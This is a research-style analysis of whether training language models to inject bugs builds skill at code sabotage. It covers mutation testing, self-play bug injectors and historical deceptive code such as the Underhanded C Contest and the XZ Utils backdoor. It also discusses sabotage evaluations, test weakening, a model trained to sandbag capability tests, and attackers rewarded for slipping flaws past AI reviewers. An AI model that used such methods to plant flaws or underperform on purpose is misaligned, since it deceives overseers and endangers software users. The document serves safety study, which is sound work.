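Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants and the tests kill 70. Of the 30 survivors, 10 are equivalent. The score excludes equivalent mutants, so it is 70/90, or about 78%. Counting them causes more trouble as the tests improve. If the programmers write tests that kill the other 20 survivors, the score should be 90/90, but anyone who divides by 100 will get 90% and may keep looking for gaps that don't exist.

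It may seem strange that a change to a program can leave its behaviour the same. The notes for *Lecture 2* of a software engineering course give a simple example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. In Python it looks like this:

```
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    return b
```

A mutation tool might replace `<` with `<=` in a function that returns `a` when `a < b` and `b` otherwise. The two versions behave differently only when the numbers are equal. The original then returns `b` and the mutant returns `a`, but these are the same number, so no test of the result can tell the versions apart.

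Nearly the same edit caused the bookshop bug. Whether such an edit changes the result depends on the rest of the program, so a tool can't recognize equivalent mutants from the edit alone.

### Why no algorithm can always decide

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and every mutant of it, whether the two are equivalent. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever.

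Let Q be any program, assumed for simplicity to need no input and print nothing. A second program runs Q and then prints 1, and a mutant of that second program prints 2 instead. If Q eventually stops, the outputs differ, so the two versions are not equivalent. If Q runs forever, neither version prints anything, so they are equivalent. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether Q stops, for any Q, which Turing proved impossible.

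Budd and colleagues also concluded that, for most programming languages of any interest, no automatic method can always produce a set of tests that kills every non-equivalent mutant of a program. With such a method, anyone could decide whether a mutant is equivalent by running the tests on it, because only an equivalent mutant would pass them all. But equivalence is undecidable in those languages.

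Some cases are still easy. The argument about `smaller` took a few sentences, and a formal proof can settle many larger cases. Testing can prove that two programs are not equivalent by finding an input that gives different results, but even a million matching results don't prove that the next input will match. Self-play SWE-RL avoids the problem by accepting an injected bug only if it makes existing tests fail. That should keep out equivalent mutants, though it also keeps out real bugs that every test misses.

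### How common they are, and how well detectors do

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies have found between 4% and 39% of mutants to be equivalent. With a range that wide, a mutation score can be almost meaningless if nobody checks whether the surviving mutants are equivalent. Suppose the tests kill 60 mutants out of 100. If 4 of the 100 are equivalent, the score is 60/96, or about 63%. If 39 are, it is 60/61, or about 98%.

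Checking by hand whether mutants are equivalent is slow, so Shu and colleagues compared automatic detectors on 3,302 pairs of original and mutated code in Java and 1,088 in C. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of mutants flagged as equivalent that really are equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent mutants that the detector flags. The researchers averaged F1 over the equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, so that a detector couldn't score well by handling only the more common kind.

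| Method | F1, Java | F1, C |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner answer | 46% | 45% |
| Best comparison of compiled code | 51% | 10% |
| Best conventional machine learning | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-4, asked directly without examples | 54% | 19% |
| Best language model trained on the task | 87% | 92% |

The first row is the score for giving the same answer to every pair, calculated from the number of pairs of each kind, and isn't one of their detectors. GPT-4 did only a little better than that on the Java pairs and much worse on the C pairs. Two models specialized in code did best, after training on labelled pairs. The one that did best on Java has only 110 million parameters and took about a twentieth of a second per pair. Comparing compiled code means checking whether both versions translate into the same machine instructions. This method scored badly partly because Shu and colleagues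 counted pairs that failed to compile as wrong answers.

The 92% and 87% are probably too optimistic for new software. The pairs come from only 37 programs, and because the team split the pairs at random, the trained models had probably seen other mutants of the same programs. About 83% of the C pairs are equivalent, far more than in ordinary use. The GPT-4 figures come from a version released in 2023, so they are out of date as a guide to what general models can do. Current models would very likely do better even without special training, but this study doesn't show by how much.

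### Faults made to order at Meta

Rule-based mutation tools produce many mutants that no engineer cares about. Meta's Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH) instead uses a language model to generate particular kinds of fault. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati et al., 2025) describes Meta's use of ACH in late 2024 to protect users' privacy in products such as WhatsApp, Instagram and the company's smart glasses.

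ACH uses one model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, for three jobs. The model first receives working code, the existing tests and an example of a past privacy bug, and writes a version of the code with a similar fault. The system keeps this mutant only if it builds and passes all the existing tests, so that any fault it contains is one those tests miss. The model then judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original. If the mutant does not seem equivalent, the model writes a new test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant, and the system runs the test to check that it does. Engineers review the test like any other change, and the mutant never goes into the product.

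Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 classes, which are units of code that group related data and functions. The numbers shrank at each step:

- The model produced 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 built and passed the existing tests.
- Of those, 2,246 were identical to the original code, the model judged another 1,016 equivalent, and it gave no clear answer on 1,173.
- That left 4,660 apparently real faults, for which the model managed to write 571 working tests.

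Almost half of the new tests (277) ran only lines that the existing tests already ran. A team that judged tests only by coverage would have thrown them away, although each caught a fault that all the others missed. In trials, engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but considered only 36% relevant to privacy. They often accepted the others for covering awkward special cases.

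The team examined several hundred mutants by hand to measure how well the model recognized equivalent ones. With uncertain answers counted as "equivalent", precision was 0.79 and recall was 0.47, so the model was usually right when it called a mutant equivalent but missed more than half of the equivalent mutants. Two simple steps raised precision to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. The system discards mutants whose text is identical to the original, and it removes comments the model added before it compares the two versions.

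Foster and colleagues attribute these higher figures to how easy most of the cases were, rather than to the model's ability. In 61% of the equivalent mutants in the sample, the model had only added a comment, typically one announcing a bug, without changing the working code. When the same model acted as judge, the comment could mislead it into treating the mutant as a real fault. This is a small warning for automated code review, where comments can also describe code inaccurately.

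The model was much better at proposing faults than at writing tests to catch them. It produced a working test for only 12% of the apparently real faults, or about 15% after Foster and colleagues allow for equivalent mutants the model had missed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because tests had to meet stricter conditions than faults, and the team used simple instructions and no special training. Still, it suggests that finding gaps in a test suite is easier for a model than writing the missing tests.

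ACH requires two of the saboteur's four skills, since the model has to target a chosen kind of harm and produce faults that pass the tests. Its targeting was imprecise, judging by how few of the tests related to privacy, and it didn't hide its changes because it was instructed to mark every one with comments. It also wasn't trained on its successful mutants. That could change, since Meta wrote in September 2025 that it was looking into fine-tuning, or further training on examples, to make the mutants more precise and relevant. A company could then end up training a bug injector to get better tests, even if it had no interest in bug repair.

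## What the injector's reward selects for

In Self-play SWE-RL, the injector gets the highest reward for bugs that the solver fixes only occasionally, whereas a saboteur needs flaws that nobody notices. These goals overlap a little, because the solver has to find a bug before fixing it. But the solver starts with tests that expose the bug, so a well-hidden bug can get the same reward as an obvious one that is hard to fix.

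Large deletions, such as removing a complicated function, are the clearest example of bugs that can be good for training but hopeless as sabotage. The solver has to rewrite the missing code without seeing it, while a reviewer would see every removed line in the patch.

### Repairing a bug and noticing one

A coding agent that knows about a bug often has more trouble fixing it than finding it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined attempts by 19 agents at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 55 tasks that no agent solved, 12 needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10, but it usually treated a symptom instead of the cause. In the bookshop, that would mean refunding the delivery charge at checkout and leaving the delivery rule wrong. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues,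 2025) found that even failed attempts had identified the right files 72–81% of the time. An agent can find the right file without finding the faulty line, so trouble finding the bug may still explain some failures.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) found that models can usually repair a defect once someone describes it, but tend to miss it while working on something else. Having the agents review their own patches helped, but it lowered their task completion rate, by 14.6 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *PROBE* (2026), ten models searched whole projects for bugs, and the best found only 20.8% of those that the maintainers had fixed. Most of the other problems the models reported were also real bugs, so they could find bugs but often missed the ones the maintainers had fixed.

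None of these studies used bugs from a trained injector. Such an injector may still learn to make bugs that are harder to notice as well as harder to repair, but the reward doesn't require this.

An injector can be rewarded for escaping notice. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (2021) describes BugLab, which trained a bug-making model against a detector that had to recognize whether code contained a bug. Detectors trained this way did better than those trained on random bugs, perhaps because the bug-making model had learned to avoid obvious ones. However, BugLab chose its bugs from a fixed list of small edits, whereas current injectors can write any code.

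### Flaws that the checks reject

Self-play SWE-RL counts a bug only if it makes the program fail tests that it originally passed. This rule excludes harmless changes, including equivalent mutants, but also every flaw that the original tests would miss. If the bookshop's suite tests only orders of 30 and 80 euros, an injector that submits the delivery bug receives −1, the same as for a patch that does nothing.

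If the test suite also includes an order of exactly 50 euros, the bug can count as valid, but then the shop's own tests would have caught it. The original tests would catch every other valid bug too. Such a bug can pass only if the injector changes the tests, and it may still fail some of them, because the check requires only some of the failures to disappear. A saboteur would much rather leave the tests alone and do harm that they don't cover. Meta's ACH keeps a mutant only if it passes all the existing tests, which is much closer to what a saboteur needs, but no model learns from the result.

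A valid bug may also do damage that no test detects. The reward is the same with or without this damage, so the training neither encourages nor discourages it.

*SWE-Hub* (2026) points out another weakness of test-based checks. Trivial changes can pass them, and faults made by small edits tend to sit close to the failing test. Real failures more often come from interactions between distant parts of a system. Self-play SWE-RL partly counters this by requiring changes to a minimum number of files, but that also makes the damage easier to notice.

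### What injection practice could still teach

The best argument that this training helps a saboteur is based on what the injector practises, whether or not the reward depends on it. For each bug, the injector has to work out which tests would reveal the damage and remove or loosen some of them. It is instructed not to give any hint that the bug is deliberate. It also has to learn how a program's parts depend on each other, so that it can break the program while keeping it running. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that people could misuse the ability to generate bugs and weaken tests to produce "vulnerable or misleading code artifacts", and Liang and colleagues give a similar warning about automated bug injection.

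The reward partly enforces the ban on hints, because a comment that gave the bug away would help the solver and could lower the injector's reward. But no automatic check looks for hints or measures how natural the bug seems. The injector also loses nothing by deleting a test outright, even though a reviewer would see the deletion in the patch, so the model practises weakening tests but not getting those changes approved.

 

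A more serious concern, which also applies to Socratic-SWE, is that the injector may learn about the blind spots of a model that later reviews code. A model could plausibly overlook mistakes in the same code it has trouble repairing. How much this matters depends on whether the injector learns anything about difficulty.

### How much the injector learns about difficulty

The reward contains less information about difficulty than it seems to. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt repairs a given bug. The injector's reward depends on how many of eight attempts succeed, which is partly luck. If the attempts are independent, the average reward is

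R(*p*) = 1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸.

The first two terms apply the ordinary rule to the average solve rate. The last term corrects for cases where all eight attempts fail and the injector receives −0.8.

A bug that the solver repairs one time in eight earns only about 0.16 on average, because about a third of the time no attempt succeeds. The average reward peaks at about 0.37, when *p* is roughly a quarter (Wei and colleagues put the best *p* at around 0.2), and stays above 0.3 for any *p* between 0.2 and 0.35. So the injector earns the most from moderately hard bugs, and the reward differs little among bugs in that range.

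This may be why the trained model repaired bugs almost as well when the injector's reward ignored the solve rate. Wei and colleagues suspect that the injector can't learn enough from a single noisy number about what made a bug hard, and that a solver can cope with practising on a mix of easy and hard bugs.

The result suggests, but doesn't prove, that the injector learned little about making bugs harder. The experiment measured how well the model repaired real bugs, not how hard the injected bugs were. The injector might have learned to make harder bugs that were no better for practice.

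Injectors can learn to make bugs that are harder to repair. Choi and colleagues tested successive versions of their injector against a solver with fixed parameters, and the solver repaired fewer and fewer of the bugs.

Evidence from other kinds of self-play is mixed on whether the reward for setting tasks matters. Wei and colleagues adapted their reward from *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a model sets itself reasoning tasks about code. Leaving the task-setting role untrained in that system lowered performance by only 1.4 points. But *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) found that a simple pass-or-fail reward for the task-setter reduced accuracy on optimization problems. If the result from Self-play SWE-RL holds for larger models, a company could stop rewarding difficulty and lose little repair skill.

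Taken to the extreme, rewarding difficulty leads away from sabotage. Wei and colleagues argue that a strong enough injector could satisfy the reward by making code incomprehensible, whatever the solver did. Few reviewers would accept such code. They present this as a theoretical problem and recommend basing bugs on varied, real code and stopping self-play before the injector gets that far. Their own training became unstable and the model produced gibberish, so they couldn't observe the effects of much longer training.

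### Drift towards unrealistic bugs

In work published in July 2026, Choi and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in practice. Their model injected and repaired bugs in short Python programs. The injector could make any edit, as long as the program still ran and failed at least one test. It received a reward of 1 if one, two or three of four repair attempts succeeded, −0.2 if none or all did, and −1 for an invalid bug. The reward did not depend on whether the bug resembled a mistake that anyone would make.

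To measure repair of more realistic bugs, the team built BugSourceBench. It has 127 held-out tasks, each with the same tests but with bugs from four sources:

- bugs that annotators planted in correct programs, imitating common slips
- faulty programs by GPT-5 mini, which annotators edited while keeping them wrong
- faulty programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was trying to solve the task
- faulty programs by the stronger gpt-oss-20b, which was also trying to solve it.

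During ordinary self-play, the solver at first got better at repairing these bugs, but then it got worse, especially on bugs from the two sources that involved people. Choi and colleagues conclude that the injector had drifted towards difficult but unrealistic bugs, so the solver was practising on the wrong things. Using separate models for the two roles didn't prevent the drift, which suggests that the reward caused it.

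The proposed remedy, Anchored Self-Play, uses 900 reference bugs drawn equally from the four sources, all from tasks outside the test. The solver trains on some of these alongside the injector's bugs. The injector also earns extra reward when its edits resemble the reference edits. For this comparison, a separate model converts each edit into a list of numbers, and similar edits get similar lists.

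The percentages of bugs repaired were as follows.

| Training | Planted by people | Edited by people | Qwen errors | gpt-oss errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Repair only | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored Self-Play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

Anchoring raised the average by 7 points over ordinary self-play. Most of the improvement was on the models' errors, with a gain of only 1.3 points on bugs that people had planted. Neither part of anchoring helped much alone. Practice on reference bugs brought the average to 29.5%, and the similarity reward brought it to 30.9%.

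Even after the late decline, the self-play model reported in the table repaired more of the planted bugs than the untrained model. A different starting model repaired slightly fewer of those bugs after ordinary self-play (50.8%) than before it (51.6%). A separate comparison in the same paper gives self-play a score of 31.7% on them, and the paper doesn't explain the difference from 63.7%, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

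### What more realistic bugs would mean

The drift is mildly reassuring about sabotage, since a reviewer is more likely to question a strange-looking bug. The remedy is less reassuring, because the realistic bugs that developers want for better practice are also useful to a saboteur, who needs bugs that look like honest mistakes. People had deliberately planted a quarter of the reference bugs and made them look like ordinary slips.

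It isn't clear how convincing the anchored injector's bugs became. Their measured similarity to the reference bugs rose, but the reward encouraged that similarity, and the team didn't test whether human readers took the bugs for honest mistakes. The reference sources also set a low standard for how hard the bugs should be for tests to catch. The bugs that annotators planted failed 66% of their tests on average, and nearly a third failed every test.

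Injectors can also learn realism without any reward for it. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trained models to reverse real bug fixes and compared the resulting bugs with other synthetic bugs, partly by asking people which they preferred. The reversed fixes reflected real programming practice better than bugs a model wrote on request.

More realistic bugs seem to get past reviewers more often. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewed code that describes computer hardware. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by models, but only 9 of 504 simple mutants of the same designs. The reviewers still caught 94% of the real bugs, but they also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs, so part of their success came from a general tendency to reject designs. The real bugs were accidental, and a model trying to hide a bug might do better or worse.

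A bug's realism can vary independently of the damage it does. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of bugs injected into machine-learning code from 1 to 5. A 1 is overt sabotage with an invented justification, a careful reviewer would flag a 2 or 3, and a 4 or 5 closely resembles an honest mistake. A reward that depends only on tests and repairs doesn't measure realism.

### The four skills

The published methods differ in which of the saboteur's skills they exercise.

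| Skill | Wei and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Choi and colleagues, with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a chosen harmful effect | Partly: the injector chooses what to break | Partly: it must break particular tests and spare others | Slightly: any failed test will do |
| Passing the tests | Only by weakening them | No | No |
| Passing review | No reviewer | No reviewer | No reviewer |
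| Looking like an honest mistake | Requested but not rewarded | Learned from reversed repairs, but not rewarded | Rewarded through similarity |

The reward trains the first skill most. The injector that Liang and colleagues trained has to make target tests fail while other designated tests still pass, so it must predict both what a change will do and what it will leave unaffected. A saboteur needs to make the same kind of prediction. But a failed test may not matter to anyone, and the injector never has to aim for a particular harm or limit it to particular circumstances.

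These rewards most clearly discourage writing bugs that pass unaltered tests, because the injector gets no credit for such bugs. Weakening the tests is a partial substitute, but it helps only a saboteur who can also get the altered tests through review. None of the three methods includes a reviewer, so an injector could get better at passing review only as a side effect of learning to write more natural code.

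The injector's skill at making a bug look like an honest mistake is the one most likely to change as the methods develop. A similarity reward trains the injector directly on how a bug looks, but Choi and colleagues have so far tried it only on small models and single functions.

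## Deliberately deceptive code written by people

Choi and colleagues rewarded their injector for bugs that resembled human mistakes, but it never had to fool a reader. People have practised fooling readers of code for decades, some for prizes and some to break into computers. Their methods, and how they were found out, better show what sabotage requires besides a bug.

### A contest for innocent-looking code

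In autumn 2004 Daniel Horn ran a contest to write programs that count votes correctly except on election day. The entries impressed Scott Craver, a professor of information security at Binghamton University, because even a very short program could behave perfectly in testing and fail only on one particular day. Craver started the Underhanded C Contest the next year, partly to identify deceptive tactics and learn what makes them possible, according to the contest's *FAQ*. It ran from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015. Entrants wrote in C, a programming language that gives programmers close control of the computer's memory and many chances to make mistakes with it.

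Each contest set an honest task and a hidden malicious goal. In 2008 the task was to redact rectangles in an image, and the goal was to let someone recover what was underneath. The Underhanded C Contest's page for 2008 reports more than 100 entries, many of which either scrambled the hidden area in a way that an insider could undo or added the original image to the end of the file. The judges saw a weakness in both approaches, because a reader may wonder why a program scrambles pixels it could simply erase, and someone may notice the extra data. The winner, John Meacham, wrote 55 lines that erased the pixels in the most obvious way but left a trace of how bright each one had been.

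The 2014 contest was set at a social network under a secret government order to archive certain messages. Entrants had to write the function that checks each message for a match, and make it reveal the surveillance to an outsider who knew where to look. The function was only supposed to read the messages, so entrants also needed an innocent-looking way for it to change something. In *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open*, Craver (2014) promised more points for leaks that would probably go unnoticed for a long time. Deniability mattered more than usual that year, because a real employee who leaked such an order on purpose would be in serious trouble.

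For the 2015 contest, Craver worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. In the contest's scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy warheads, but neither will let inspectors see the radiation measurements, which would reveal secrets about its weapons. A program therefore compares each warhead with a reference and answers only yes or no. Entrants had to write the comparison code so that the country being inspected could pass off a fake warhead as real.

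The program still had to reject other objects that didn't match. Entries earned more points if the host could easily arrange the conditions for the false match and those conditions rarely arose by accident. Using a common formula also raised the score, because an unusual one would be hard to justify. Together with the points for readability and deniability, these rules covered all four of the saboteur's skills.

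### What the judges looked for

Entrants explained their trick in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without knowing it. Programs scored higher if they were short and readable, because it is harder to hide a bug in them, and if the bug would pass for an innocent error once found. In 2015 the organizers also asked people with inspection experience how realistic the attacks were.

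The 2015 Underhanded C Contest received over 40 entries, and about a third relied on the same trick (Craver, 2016, *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*). Few of those made the shortlist. Some assumed that the host could tamper with the program's input, some left out a safety check that any C programmer would expect, and others failed only under contrived conditions. Craver was also suspicious of an entry that copied its data into a more complicated structure than the task needed.

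Linus Åkesson won with about 60 lines of code that compare the measurements by a standard method. The flaw comes from a mismatch between two files that each look ordinary alone, and nothing else in the code would make a reviewer suspicious. Self-play SWE-RL would probably reject a bug like this, because an ordinary test suite is unlikely to contain the unusual measurements that trigger it.

Many experienced programmers had the same idea. A trick becomes much less effective once reviewers have seen it a few times, so a saboteur needs variety as well as skill. Claude Sonnet 4 also lacked variety in the experiments by Sonwane and colleagues, where most of its deliberate bugs fell into two categories.

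Even readers who know that a program contains a flaw can struggle to find it. Craver complained that the 2013 entries took a lot of judging, especially because some entrants gave no hints about their bugs. One of the runners-up still confused Craver when the results came out.

### Contests in obscurity, and contests in other languages

Craver describes the underhanded contest as in many ways the exact opposite of the older International Obfuscated C Code Contest, which began in 1984 and rewards programs for being as strange as possible. Entrants to the obfuscated contest have laid out their code to look like pictures, and have squeezed a flight simulator and a chess program into a few kilobytes. Its prizes have had names such as "Worst Abuse of the C preprocessor".

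Both contests reward deep knowledge of C's oddities. But an obfuscated program makes a reviewer suspicious, while a good underhanded program leaves the reviewer wrongly believing they understand it. One entrant in 2013 used an obscure feature of C to turn a line of nonsense inside a comment into active code. Craver enjoyed the trick but thought it too visible, and anyone who noticed the line would know it was intentional.

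Programmers have since organized underhanded contests for cryptography, Rust, and Solidity. Rust was designed to prevent many of C's memory errors, and people use Solidity to write programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain. So the people who know these languages best don't seem to think that deceptive code has to rely on C's quirks.

### The Linux kernel, 2003

In 2003, Linux developers kept the master copy of the kernel, the core of the operating system, in a program called BitKeeper. The company behind BitKeeper also maintained a public copy in an older system, CVS, because some developers disliked BitKeeper. That November, someone broke into the server that held the public copy and added two lines. They looked like a routine check for invalid requests, but they gave complete control of the machine to any program that made one particular request. The log credited the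 change to David Miller, a trusted kernel developer, according to Linux Today's *Linux Kernel 'Back Door' Attempt*.

Changes to the public copy did not flow back into the master. Larry McVoy, the company's founder, explained in an email, *Re: BK2CVS problem* (2003), that the intruder apparently hoped a developer working from the copy would send in a patch with the two lines among its other changes. The attempt therefore relied on the reputations of Miller and whichever developer passed the lines on.

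The attempt failed because McVoy's company compared the public copy with its own every night, using checksums, which are short numbers calculated from a file's contents. The mismatch exposed the change without anyone having to understand the code, and McVoy had removed it within 24 hours. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, told Robin Miller and Joe Barr in *Linux kernel development process thwarts subversion attempt* that the code "was made to look innocuous". Torvalds thought such a change could be very hard to detect in a project whose main copy really was in CVS, since it amounted to two lines in about five million.

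The code alone might have passed for a mistake, because it differed from a harmless check by a single character and C programmers often make the same slip. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) nevertheless describes it as unquestionably a backdoor. The best evidence is that the lines had no record of approval, were missing from the master copy, and arrived through a break-in. Even when a flaw looks like an accident in the code, its history can suggest that someone planted it. Nobody has identified the culprit.

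### The "hypocrite commits", 2020–2021

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux maintainers, the people who decide which patches to accept, would notice deliberate bugs. Using two invented identities, they submitted patches that appeared to fix small problems but introduced new ones. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a codebase). The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later described the patches as sent "under false identities", in a report that Machek (2021) quotes in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*.

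The experiment's two accounts sent five patches, but only three contained real bugs. One of the others was an ordinary bug fix sent from the wrong account, and the other was a failed attempt at a bug that turned out to be correct. The maintainers accepted none of the three buggy patches, though not always because they had spotted the bug, according to Jonathan Corbet's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021), on the news site LWN. With so few patches, and some rejected for other reasons, we can learn very little about how often such patches would get through.

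The maintainers were still deceived. They believed they were dealing with well-meaning strangers, and one reviewer tried to mentor the supposed newcomer, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). They learned the truth only because the researchers wrote a paper about the project and began to publicize it in November 2020. Another reader pointed out that a real attacker would not have done that.

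The affair escalated in April 2021, when someone else at the university submitted a poor patch based on the output of an experimental bug-finding tool and maintainers mistook it for another deliberate attack. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that the April patches were sent in good faith, although it admits that they were superfluous and of poor quality. Experienced maintainers had therefore misjudged intent in both directions, since they had earlier treated deliberate bugs as ordinary submissions. When a participant in the LWN discussion suggested that malicious patches might be easier to catch than innocent buggy ones, a kernel developer, viro (2021), asked for "some kind of evidence" and doubted that there was any.

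The response shows how much work suspicion can create. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, proposed undoing 190 of the university's earlier patches. Most were acceptable on a second look, and 42 were still due for removal when Corbet wrote. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the board eventually had to recheck 435 contributions. A saboteur whose flaw looks like an accident avoids such a search.

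### XZ Utils, 2024

The attack on XZ Utils took much longer. XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and nearly every Linux system includes it. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021 a contributor who went by the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following year several other accounts, with hardly any other activity online, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Many investigators suspect that the same people were behind all these accounts. By early 2023 Jia Tan could add code without anyone else's approval and soon began publishing new versions.

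The backdoor was added in February 2024, more than two years after the first patch. It let whoever held a secret key run commands on an affected machine through the program administrators use to log in remotely. The software still compressed files as usual. Most of the malicious code was in files disguised as test data, and the step that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public codebase, where other developers would normally look.

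Jia Tan had also weakened the testing in advance. Google runs a service that automatically tests XZ Utils, and in 2023 Jia Tan asked its maintainers to switch off one feature in those tests. The technical explanation sounded reasonable, and they agreed. The change probably made the later backdoor less likely to cause a visible failure. This is the closest real counterpart to the test weakening in Self-play SWE-RL, except that the injector only has to submit a file and doesn't need to persuade anyone.

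Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that remote logins were using more processor time than usual and taking about half a second longer. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024. By then several Linux distributions had included the backdoored version in their test releases, but most systems in ordinary use didn't have it yet. The public still doesn't know who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a group.

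### What bug injection leaves out

In all of these cases except the Minnesota experiment, the deceptive code had to produce a specific effect that served a specific person or group, and otherwise behave normally. The reward for a model trained to inject bugs doesn't depend on either of these requirements.

The contest entries also had to convince a reader, and Craver often objected that losing entries were implausible, for example because they stored data in an odd way or left out a check without an apparent reason. A solver trying to make tests pass doesn't judge whether code is plausible, so an injector can't learn from its reward which lines would make a reader suspicious.

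The real attempts also needed access and a cover story, which took far more effort than the code did. The 2003 intruder broke into a server and used a developer's name. The Minnesota researchers made up two identities. Jia Tan did more than two years of mostly useful work. In self-play, by contrast, the injector gets a private copy of the project and permission to break it.

For an AI system, though, these may be the least important omissions. A company that uses a coding agent gives it access to the codebase on the first day and a task that explains why it is changing the code, both of which human saboteurs had to work for. The agent is worse off in that it usually can't choose its project or wait two years for the right moment. But if access and a cover story come with the job, injection practice would mainly have to teach the model to control a bug's effect and get the bug past a reader.

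The human examples are an imperfect guide to sabotage. Contest entries are selected partly for wit, and Craver gave extra points for humour, irony and spite, such as a bug in a routine that checks for errors. Entrants wrote whole programs and could design everything around the flaw, whereas a saboteur usually has to fit it into other people's code. The judges also knew that every entry was malicious. A duller bug than any of the winners might be more likely to get past a busy reviewer who expects honest work.

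The real cases have the opposite problem, because they include only attempts that came to light. A nightly comparison of files exposed the first, the researchers themselves disclosed the second, and an engineer curious about slow logins found the third. No case came to light through a reviewer recognizing a patch as sabotage. Code from successful attempts, if there have been any, may still be in use, or may have been fixed by someone who took the sabotage for an ordinary bug.

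## Whether injection skill carries over to sabotage

The most direct way to test whether training a model to inject bugs makes it better at sabotage is to give it the same sabotage tasks before and after the training. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. The teams that train bug injectors measure how well their models repair bugs, and sometimes how hard the injected bugs are to repair, but not whether the models have become better at hiding harmful flaws.

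Liang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared bugs injected before and after further training, but they measured only how hard the bugs were to repair, and even the earlier injector had already practised injection. The three rounds of further training also used only 364 injection attempts in total, whereas Xiao and colleagues used 12,000 bugs in each round. With so little practice, any gain in sabotage skill might have been too small to detect even if someone had tested for it.

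The remaining evidence is indirect. Some researchers have measured how well existing models sabotage code when told to, and others have trained models to attack in related tasks.

### Measuring sabotage skill

In Anthropic's 2024 game, where one model tried to slip several consequential bugs past another, the attacker won about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. Anthropic had set up the game to favour the attacker in several ways, so it didn't take either figure as a strong sign of danger. These models are long out of date, but the tenfold difference shows that an attacker's score depends heavily on the reviewer, so a comparison of a model before and after training has to use the same reviewer both times.

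Low win rates also make small gains hard to detect. Researchers would need almost 700 games with each version of the model to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% win rate from a 15% one at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 1% from 1.5% would take nearly 8,000 games with each version. A reviewer of medium strength is therefore a more useful opponent than a very strong one.

*CTRL-ALT-DECEIT: Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D* (2025) is closer to the work that AI companies now give to agents. It adds sabotage tasks to MLE-Bench, a set of realistic machine-learning engineering problems. Some tasks require the agent to plant a backdoor, and others require it to make a model that fails on new data. Frontier agents made "meaningful progress" on the tasks. The result comes from existing agents, so it doesn't show where their skill came from. But the code is public, so anyone with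 a model from before and after injection training could run the tasks on both versions.

Such a test works only if the model tries its best. Anthropic trained a model to hide its abilities, and its score on a test of dangerous capabilities fell to 36.1% of its normal level. Further training brought the score back to 95.6%. The agents in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* could also aim for a chosen score below their real ability. Refusals cause the same problem. If a model refuses half of all requests to plant a flaw, and injection training makes it refuse none, its success rate would double even if it got no better at hiding flaws.

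### An attacker rewarded for getting past review

The best evidence on training comes from *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), in which a group at Amazon trained models to hide security flaws in patches while other models learned to catch them. The group wanted better reviewers and intended to discard the attackers afterwards.

The attacker starts with a patch that does a useful piece of work, such as adding a feature. It also receives a place in the code and a kind of security flaw to introduce there. Software then runs the changed program in an isolated container and tries to exploit the flaw. Four reviewers, whose parameters stay fixed for the moment, read the patch and estimate how likely it is to be harmful. The attacker's reward is

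*R* = *F* × (1 − *q*),

where *F* is 1 if the patch meets all the conditions and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* is the reviewers' average confidence in the correct answer. If they are 68% confident that a harmful patch is harmful, the attacker earns 0.32. If they are only 32% confident, it earns 0.68. Sometimes the attacker has to write a harmless patch instead, and then it earns more if the reviewers wrongly suspect it. This stops the reviewers from treating every patch by the attacker as harmful.

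These rules are nearly the reverse of those in Self-play SWE-RL.

| | Injector in Self-play SWE-RL | Attacker in *Peer Pressure* |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Some must fail | All must pass |
| Useful work | None | The patch must complete its task |
| Harm | Any failed test will do | An exploit of the assigned kind must work |
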